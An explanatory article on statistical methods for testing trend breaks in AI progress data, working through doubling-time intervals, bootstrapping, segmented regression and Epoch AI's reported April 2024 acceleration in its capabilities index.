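# Statistical tests for trend breaks in AI progress data and the forking-paths problem

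## What a trend break is and which data are tested for one

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope or level of a trend. Economists look for breaks in growth and inflation figures, and people who follow artificial intelligence look for them in measures of how fast AI models improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, reported a break in the best score on its capability index. The score's yearly rise nearly doubled, from about 8 points before April 2024 to about 15 points afterwards.

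For that claim to hold, the best score must have grown at a fairly steady rate before the date and at a faster, fairly steady rate since; a brief spurt in the spring of 2024 would not be enough. A point on the index must represent the same amount of progress in 2022 as in 2025, or the line may bend only because the scale is uneven. The models on the chart must be the ones that led at the time. The gap between the two rates must also be larger than chance would produce, which is harder to establish if the analyst chose the dates, the metric or the models after seeing the data (the forking-paths problem).

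Forecasts and safety policies with capability thresholds both depend on whether a trend has broken. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast of the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast from somewhat under 20 hours to 24 because it was unclear whether recent growth had outpaced the long-run trend. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic tracked its models' progress with a version of Epoch AI's index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its own safety policy.

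### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis because, on an ordinary axis, steady exponential growth looks flat for years and then seems to take off near the end of the chart, whatever year the chart ends. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is an example. Epoch AI puts it at 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 (2019), 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 (2025). On an ordinary chart one metre high, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 would be four centimetres from the bottom and GPT-3 less than a millimetre.

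A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity $y$ starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $T$ years, then

$$y = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log_2 y = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

The second equation describes a straight line through the logarithms, called a log-linear trend. Its slope, $1/T$, is the number of doublings per year, where $T$ is the doubling time, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Multiplying every value by the same constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so a measure that is wrong by a constant factor, even a large one, can still give the correct growth rate.

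### Slope changes, level shifts, outliers and scatter

Take an invented quantity that doubles every year, and let something happen to it in year 5.

| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Level shift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
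| Outlier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Scatter | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7 | 18 | 29 | 70 |

A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. Here the quantity starts to quadruple each year, so the doubling time falls from twelve months to six. The slope ratio, which is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it, is 2. A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate. Here the series jumps to 64 and then goes back to doubling, staying at four times the old trend. Both are trend breaks. An outlier is a single value far off a trend that otherwise continues unchanged. Scatter is the ordinary variation of measurements around a line. It can be mistaken for a trend break, since someone who looked only at years 4 and 5 of the last row would see growth of 2.6 times in a year and might announce an acceleration.

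These distinctions matter most for forecasting. By year 10, the series with the slope change would reach 32,768 and the one with the level shift 2,048, while the undisturbed trend would reach 512. Through year 5, the series with the level shift and the one with the outlier are identical, so no statistical method could separate them before year 6. If the data are noisy, telling a level shift from a slope change takes several more observations.

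A dispute over a possible trend break arose in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models and suspected a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the points quite well. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

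### Training compute

Of the three series that analysts most often test for breaks, training compute has the simplest unit. A floating-point operation (FLOP) means the same thing in any year, so analysts only have to take the logarithm, but the operations are hard to count. Epoch AI compiles the figures. Where a developer publishes enough detail, it estimates roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus a little for later training stages. For gpt-oss-120b, Epoch AI worked from the hardware, multiplying 2.1 million chip-hours by the chip's speed and an assumed 30% utilisation.

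Other developers disclose much less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a factor of five, and its range for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten. Errors of that size matter a lot when judging a supposed break in the last year or two of a series, though they are tiny compared with the 260,000-fold rise from GPT-2 to Grok 4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. It exists because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out: within months or a few years the best models score close to 100%, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed how to stitch many benchmarks together, using the method by which examiners compare students who sat different papers. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

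$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the table of known scores. In the example that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but a model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on one and from 25% to 72% on the other. Raw percentages are therefore a poor guide to speed.

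The current method includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates, so any straight line in the results comes from the data. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it makes absolute slopes meaningless. A slope of 15 points a year is informative only when compared with another slope on the same index. Scores of old models also shift a little whenever new results are added.

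ECI needs no logarithmic axis because the index already behaves much like a logarithm. At its launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, METR's measure of task length. The index measures only performance on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

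### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that length was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Charts of the series use a logarithmic axis for the time horizon.

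Equal multiples of the time horizon need not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress would therefore seem to speed up while models crossed the easier range, even if their underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

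The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. That is reassuring about slopes, but the doubling time could also be off if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, and the published data are not enough to check this.

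By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR came to label estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

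### Record-setting models

Developers release many models not meant to be the best, such as smaller, cheaper versions of larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scores lower on ECI than o1, which OpenAI released ten months earlier. A trend through all models would mix progress at the top with changes in what companies choose to sell. Claims about the speed of progress therefore usually rest on record-setting models, which scored higher than every model released before them.

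To extract them, an analyst sorts the models by release date and keeps a running maximum. Each model that beats the maximum stays in the series and becomes the new one to beat, and all others drop out. In its analysis of April 2024 Epoch AI started with 149 models released over four years and ended with 17. Applying the rule to the published scores gives this list:

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
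| Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 |
| Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 |
| Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 |
| Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 |
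| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

Only six of these models came out before April 2024, three of them within eight weeks of one another, so the "before" slope is estimated from little data. Some places on the list are also very uncertain. Claude 3 Opus scored less than one point above GPT-4, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's score is 114.6 to 132.7.

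A running maximum also favours models whose scores happen to be too high, and it can make an outlier look like a lasting change. In the invented series above, the outlier of 64 in year 5 counts as a record. The ordinary values in years 6 and 7 don't exceed it, so they drop out. This leaves 1, 2, 4, 8, 64, which an analyst could easily mistake for a level shift or the start of a faster trend.

Records can also be missing. METR warns readers not to treat its list as complete, since it lacks the capacity to test every notable release. In mid-2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If any of these would have set a record, the series is missing a data point near its recent end, where a new break would first appear.

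## Estimating a doubling time and its uncertainty

Once an analyst has a list of models with their dates and measurements, the growth rate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Papers on AI trends usually take logarithms to base 10 and write the line as

$$\log_{10} y = a + bt,$$

where $y$ is the measured quantity, $t$ the date in years, $a$ a constant and $b$ the slope. The standard fitting method, ordinary least squares, chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. A slope of 1 means that the quantity grows tenfold each year. Doubling a number adds $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, to its logarithm, so the doubling time in years is

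$$T = \frac{\log_{10} 2}{b} \approx \frac{0.301}{b}.$$

The yearly growth factor is $10^b$, which equals $2^{12/T}$ if $T$ is the doubling time in months. OpenAI's 2018 figure for training compute, a doubling time of 3.4 months, therefore implies a yearly growth factor of about 11.5, while a doubling time of six months implies a factor of 4. Shortening the doubling time by a month increases growth more when the doubling time is already short. Going from 12 months to 11 raises the yearly factor from 2 to about 2.1, but going from 4 months to 3 raises it from 8 to 16. Analysts report the slope of ECI directly in points a year, so it needs no conversion.

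### The confidence interval of a doubling time

If a fit gives a slope of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10, the estimated doubling time is 0.301/0.60 years, or 6.0 months. The standard error is roughly how far the estimated slope would typically be from the true slope if the same trend produced a new set of scattered points. A 95% confidence interval for the slope extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.40 to 0.80, which corresponds to doubling times from 9.0 down to 4.5 months. The interval for the doubling time therefore extends 3.0 months above the estimate but only 1.5 months below it.

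The doubling time's interval is lopsided because the slope is in the denominator. A slope one-third lower lengthens the doubling time by half, while a slope one-third higher shortens it by only a quarter. Analysts should therefore convert the two ends of the slope's interval into doubling times. Calculating a standard error for the doubling time itself, here about 1.0 month, and going two standard errors each way gives 4.0 to 8.0 months, which is too low at both ends.

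*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case close to this one. For the training compute of 72 AI systems of ordinary scale released between 2010 and 2022, it gives a slope of about 0.6 and a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 9.0 months. The upper tail of the interval gets longer as the slope becomes less certain. For example, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design experiments, gives one doubling time as 14.0 months, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months.

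If the slope's interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit. Suppose the slope is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12, so its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.44. The upper end corresponds to a doubling time of 8.2 months. As the slope falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit. At zero the quantity never doubles, and below zero it shrinks. The analyst can only say that if the quantity is growing, its doubling time is at least 8.2 months.

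Software that converts such intervals mechanically produces meaningless ranges. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope between 0.0 and 1.1 and a doubling time between −4.1 and 35.5 months. A negative doubling time is a halving time, so the plausible values do not lie between those two numbers. The slope's interval instead implies a doubling time of at least 3.3 months with no upper limit, which fits their conclusion that they could not find a consistent trend in games.

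Using two standard errors is also only an approximation. With few points, the estimate of the scatter is itself uncertain, so the interval has to be wider. The correct multiplier is 2.1 for 17 models, 2.6 for seven and 3.2 for five.

### Why short windows give uncertain rates

The standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{n-2}},$$

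where $n$ is the number of models, $\bar t$ their average date and $e_i$ the vertical distance of model $i$ from the line. The quantity $s$ measures the scatter. More scatter makes the slope less certain, while more models and a wider spread of dates make it more certain. For $n$ points spaced evenly over a window of $L$ years, the sum under the root is close to $nL^2/12$, so

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{s}{L}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}.$$

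If releases keep the same pace, halving the window halves both $L$ and $n$. The shorter span doubles the standard error, and the loss of half the models multiplies it by a further $\sqrt 2$, for a total of about 2.8. If the slope of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10 came from eight years of data, shorter windows with the same scatter would give the following:

| Window | Standard error | 95% interval for the slope | Doubling time |
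|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 4.5 to 9.0 months |
| 4 years | 0.28 | 0.034 to 1.17 | 3.1 months to about 9 years |
| 2 years | 0.80 | −1.00 to 2.20 | 1.6 months or more, no upper limit |

Claims that progress has recently sped up usually rest on windows of one to three years, where this effect is severe. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 per year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, it estimated a factor of 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. These intervals correspond to doubling times of 5.5 to 6.4 months for the long window and 3.4 to 20.5 months for the short one. The central estimates barely differ, but the recent data are compatible with both OpenAI's 3.4 months and a doubling time six times as long.

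On the logarithmic scale, the short window's interval is more than nine times as wide as the long window's. Under the formula, a window 6.4 times shorter would have an interval 16 times as wide if models were released at a constant pace. The actual ratio is probably smaller because the database includes more models per year in recent years.

Having few models also makes the estimate less certain. When Epoch AI fitted a line to only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it got growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. Fitting all of OpenAI's top models gave 5.3x a year, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x, and Epoch AI considered that estimate more representative.

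### The first and last points

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the measurements:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\,\log_{10} y_i}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

A model's weight is proportional to the distance between its date and the average date. Models near the middle of the window hardly affect the slope, and the first and last affect it most. Statisticians call this leverage. With five yearly points, a factor-of-two error in the middle one doesn't change the slope, but overstating the last one by a factor of two raises the slope by 0.06, which would turn a doubling time of 6.0 months into 5.5.

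An outlier's effect on an estimated growth rate depends on where it falls in the fitted period. Two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than other models of their time. Epoch AI fitted trends to models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A single line from 2010 to 2024 gives growth of 5.3 times a year with or without the AlphaGo systems, because 2017 is near the middle of that period. When Epoch AI let the line bend once, the best-fitting bend fell in January 2018, right next to the two outliers. Growth after the bend was 3.3 times a year with them in the data and 4.2 times without them.

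A rate computed from two endpoints ignores all the other models. Epoch AI's compute figures for GPT-2 (February 2019) and Grok 4 (July 2025) imply that training compute doubled every 4.3 months, or grew 7.0 times a year. Starting instead from GPT-3, released fifteen months after GPT-2, gives a doubling time of 5.8 months, or growth of 4.2 times a year. Most readers would not think to question the choice of starting model. If Grok 4's figure alone were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the 5.8 months could be anywhere between 5.3 and 6.4.

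With 24 evenly spaced models, the endpoint method has about twice the standard error of a fitted line. It also gives no estimate of that error, because a line through two points fits them exactly and leaves no residuals.

For time horizons, the points with the most leverage include the newest models' estimates above 16 hours, which METR considers unreliable.

### What the standard formula leaves out

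The formula for the standard error is correct only if each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. Record-setting models violate this because developers reuse data, code and chips from one model to the next, so a model above the trend tends to have neighbours above it too. The running maximum strengthens the dependence, since each new record must exceed the last. If neighbouring deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error in a long series is about 1.7 times what the formula gives. A few very expensive projects are also likely to dominate the trend in record-setting compute budgets, which is why Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting lines to them.

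Releases also come in clusters, such as the three ECI records of December 2021 and January 2022. The formula uses their dates but treats them as three independent readings. Three models released within a few weeks of each other use much the same hardware and methods, so they give less information about a trend than three spread over a year.

The effect of measurement error depends on its pattern. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't change the slope. Independent errors add to the scatter, which widens the interval the formula gives. An error that affects recent models more than old ones changes the slope, but can't be detected from the scatter.

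Some errors in time horizons have affected recent models more than older ones, which biases the estimated doubling time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The human task times may introduce a similar bias. When METR's researchers estimate a task's length instead of timing people, about 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, as the highest values in noisy data tend to be, and this would inflate the best models' horizons. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

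A bias that lowers the most recent values by 30% removes about half a doubling. For a quantity that doubles every 131 days, that is 6% of the doublings over three years but 18% of those over one year.

None of this means that METR's method creates the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, only to plot them or fit a line to them.

### The bootstrap over models

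Many analysts of AI trends use the bootstrap instead of the formula. It draws models at random from the original list, with replacement, to make a new list in which some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the line to the new list, records the slope, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. The middle 95% of the slopes serve as the confidence interval. Epoch AI did this 500 times for the largest models and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with 80% of the estimates between 3.7 and 4.6. Start years from 2017 to 2019 gave very similar results.

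Drawing models at random shows how much the slope depends on which models are on the list. The last model is missing from about a third of the draws, so if the slope depends heavily on that one point, the interval will be wide. Sevilla and colleagues also accounted for measurement uncertainty by multiplying each compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in each of 1,000 draws.

Like the formula, the ordinary bootstrap treats the models as independent. It breaks up clusters and runs of related models, so its intervals can also be too narrow. Every resample keeps any errors shared by all recent models and lacks any important release that nobody tested. With five or six models, the interval is only a rough guide because so few distinct resamples are possible.

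### The bootstrap over tasks

The choice of test tasks also adds random error to time-horizon estimates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure. They created 10,000 alternative versions of the test, each time sampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts by the AI models. For each version, they recalculated every model's horizon and refitted the line. The doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

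That is fairly precise considering how uncertain the individual horizons are. In METR's January 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. But a draw with many hard tasks lowers all the models' horizons together, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope much. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

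The errors do not always cancel. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of its difference from Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which it did especially well. Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time and was at the recent end of the series, where a change in a horizon estimate affects the slope most.

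A bootstrap over tasks keeps the list of models fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having few models. It would produce an interval even for a line through two models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in the trend for those years alone. They also ran a separate bootstrap over models to see how much the choice of models affected their forecast. Resampling both models and tasks in each draw would cover both sources of uncertainty.

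Resampling old tasks also cannot show how tasks of a different kind would change the estimate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should have been closer together. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and the lists of models also differed slightly.

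## Fitting a line that bends: segmented regression

A single straight line has only one slope, so an analyst who suspects that growth changed has to fit a line with two. Segmented regression fits two or more line segments to a series. With one break, the usual model is

$$y = a + bt + c \cdot \max(0,\; t - d).$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the measured quantity (or the score itself, for ECI), $t$ is the date in years, and $d$ is the break date. Before $d$ the last term is zero, so the line has height $a$ at $t = 0$ and slope $b$. After $d$ the last term adds $c$ to $y$ each year, so the slope becomes $b + c$ and the slope ratio is $(b+c)/b$. Growth sped up if $c$ is positive and slowed down if $c$ is negative.

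The last term starts from zero at the break date, so the two segments always meet there. The line bends but cannot jump. An analyst who wants to allow a jump adds one more term:

$$y = a + bt + g \cdot \mathbf{1}[t > d] + c \cdot \max(0,\; t - d).$$

The bracketed term is 0 up to the break date and 1 after it, so $g$ is the size of the jump. Fitting this equation gives the same result as fitting one line to the AI models before $d$ and a separate line to those after it. Perron and Zhu (2005) analyse both versions in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*.

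The choice between a bent line and two separate lines depends on how we assume progress happens. The bent line assumes that the level doesn't jump at the break, which makes sense if the cause works gradually, such as faster growth in spending. Separate lines allow a jump, so they suit a new technique that raises scores at once. They can fit any series at least as well as the bent line because they have an extra number to adjust. But if the trend bends without a jump, they date the break even less precisely than the bent line does.

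### Searching for the break date

If the analyst knows $d$, fitting the bent line is no harder than fitting a straight one. The value of $\max(0, t-d)$ is a known number for every model, and ordinary least squares finds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one step. No such formula exists for $d$ itself, so the standard approach is to try many dates:

1. Choose a list of candidate dates.
2. For each one, fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ by least squares.
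3. Add up the squared vertical distances between the models and the fitted line. This total is the residual sum of squares.
4. Keep the date with the smallest total.

The list of candidate break dates usually leaves out those near either end of the series, where a segment would have only one or two models to fit and could pass almost exactly through them.

Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, points out two drawbacks of this grid search. It becomes slow with several breaks, since 5,000 candidate dates make about 12.5 million pairs. The standard errors of the slopes can also come out too small if the analyst treats the chosen date as known in advance.

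Muggeo's own method estimates the break date and the slopes together. It starts from a guessed date and fits separate lines to the data before and after it. Unless the guess was right, the lines leave a gap at that date, and the method takes the date where they cross as its next guess. It repeats this until the gap is close to zero. The free R package "segmented" implements the method and handles several breaks at once. The method can settle on a date that fits better than nearby dates but may not be the best overall, so Muggeo recommends running it from several starting guesses.

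### Epoch AI's bend of April 2024

Epoch AI used a grid search for its analysis of ECI. The standard index leaves out models from before 2023, so Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021, accepting older models with as few as three benchmark scores. The record-setting models all had at least four. The extension hardly changed the rankings. Epoch AI then fitted the bent line to the 17 record-setters from Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro at 5,000 candidate dates, with none in the first or last tenth of the range.

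The best date was April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. If $t$ counts years from the release of Gopher on December 8, 2021, the fitted line is

$$\text{ECI} = 109.9 + 8.3\,t + 7.1 \cdot \max(0,\; t - 2.33).$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, released 3.95 years after Gopher, the line gives 154.3. The model's actual score was 154.0.

Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published scores. A single straight line through the 17 points rises by 10.9 points a year and leaves a residual sum of squares of about 237. The bent line leaves about 138. Since a more flexible line always fits at least as well, Epoch AI compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges a penalty for each fitted number:

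$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the residual sum of squares, and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. The formula gives 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent line, which match the figures Epoch AI published. Lower is better, so the criterion favours the bend. However, the break date adds the same penalty as any other parameter, which may be too small for a date picked from thousands of candidates.

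The bent line fits recent models much better than earlier ones. The six models before the bend account for about 111 of the remaining squared error of 138, and three of those models account for 105. Gopher lies 5.9 points below the line, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lie 6.5 and 5.3 points above it. These misses suggest that growth before the bend was not steady. The best score rose by 22 points in the fifteen months from Gopher to GPT-4, then by only 1.5 points in the thirteen months to GPT-4 Turbo. The slope of 8.3 before the bend averages fast growth and almost no growth, so the data might also show a pause in 2023 followed by a return to fast growth.

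The early rate of progress is hard to estimate. Epoch AI gives a range of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 82 to 110 for Gopher. It advises caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that excluding them does not substantially change its conclusions. Dropping the four oldest models still leaves an acceleration, but changes its size a great deal. The only remaining models from before April 2024 are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are less than a point apart. A bend at the end of February 2024 gives 1.3 points a year before it and 16.0 after it, a ratio of about 12. Earlier dates, back to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, fit these 13 models exactly as well, because the first segment has only GPT-4 to fit and can always pass through it.

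The later slope is better supported, and newer models provide a check on it. Extended to June 2026, the bent line gives a best score of 162.9 and the straight line 156.9. Claude Fable 5, which set the record that June, scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. By November the bent line had reached 169 and the straight line 161, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The scores come from later versions of the index, but the two models that set its scale have kept their values. Progress has therefore been at least as fast as the second segment implied.

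Epoch AI corrected its method after publication. It had fitted the second segment and then moved it up or down until it met the first one at the break date. Moving a line away from its least-squares position makes it fit its points worse, so a reader suggested fitting both segments together, as the formula with $\max(0, t-d)$ does. The correction changed the slopes by only about 0.1 points a year and the best break date from April 9 to April 8, so the result depended little on how the segments were joined.

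### How well the data determine the slopes and the date

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI used a bootstrap over its full list of models, picking out the record-setters in each sample and searching for the best bend again. The record-setters change from draw to draw. When the original GPT-4 is missing, for example, the version of June 2023 can take its place with a score four points lower. The middle 90% of the results were as follows:

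| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The intervals for the two slopes do not overlap, and the interval for the slope ratio lies entirely above 1, the value for no change. This supports a bend but is not a test for one. Each refit uses the bend date that best fits its sample, so the procedure would tend to find bends even in samples from a straight trend.

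The interval for the date is seventeen months long, in a series that covers less than four years. Refitting the 17 original points with the bend fixed at other dates shows why:

| Break date | Residual sum of squares | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2023 | 210 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 1.70 |
| October 8, 2023 | 168 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 1.98 |
| January 8, 2024 | 150 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 1.93 |
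| April 8, 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| July 8, 2024 | 146 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 1.86 |
| October 8, 2024 | 163 | 9.2 | 17.2 | 1.86 |

Each of these bent lines fits better than the straight line (237). The ratio stays between 1.7 and 2.0 even though the break date moves by a year and a half, so an analyst could be badly wrong about the date and still get the size of the acceleration roughly right.

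Moving the bend changes the fitted line very little. With the slopes unchanged, a three-month delay would lower the later segment by 1.8 points, a quarter of the 7.1-point difference between the yearly slopes, and small changes in the slopes can offset much of that. The models typically lie about 3.3 points from the line, so such a small difference is hard to detect. A jump is easier to date because, if the best score rose ten points in one day, putting the break on the wrong side of even one model would leave that model about ten points off the line.

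In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) states that the error in the estimated location of a bend shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. Halving the error for a jump takes only twice as many. Hansen's example, which relates economic growth in the United States to government debt over 218 years, has far more data than any series on AI progress. Even so, the best-fitting bend, at a debt of 44% of GDP, has a 90% interval from 31% to 70%.

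How often the interval contains the true location also depends on how it is calculated. In Hansen's simulations, intervals meant to contain it 90% of the time did so only 67 to 75% of the time when they extended a fixed number of standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals made from the middle 90% of bootstrap results contained it too often, 91 to 99% of the time, with the highest rates when the bend was slight. Epoch AI's interval is of this second kind, so it may be wider than necessary, though its bootstrap draws new samples in a different way.

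Hansen recommends keeping every date whose fit is nearly as good as the best one:

$$n \cdot \frac{\text{RSS}(d) - \text{RSS}_{\min}}{\text{RSS}_{\min}} \le 2.7.$$

The limit of 2.7 gives a 90% interval in large samples. For the 17 ECI records, the interval includes every date with a residual sum of squares up to about 160, from mid-November 2023 to about September 20, 2024. That range is ten months long instead of seventeen months, but 17 models is a small sample. Hansen's more careful bootstrap raised the limit to 3.3 even with 218 observations, and a limit of 3.3 would widen the ECI range to about a year.

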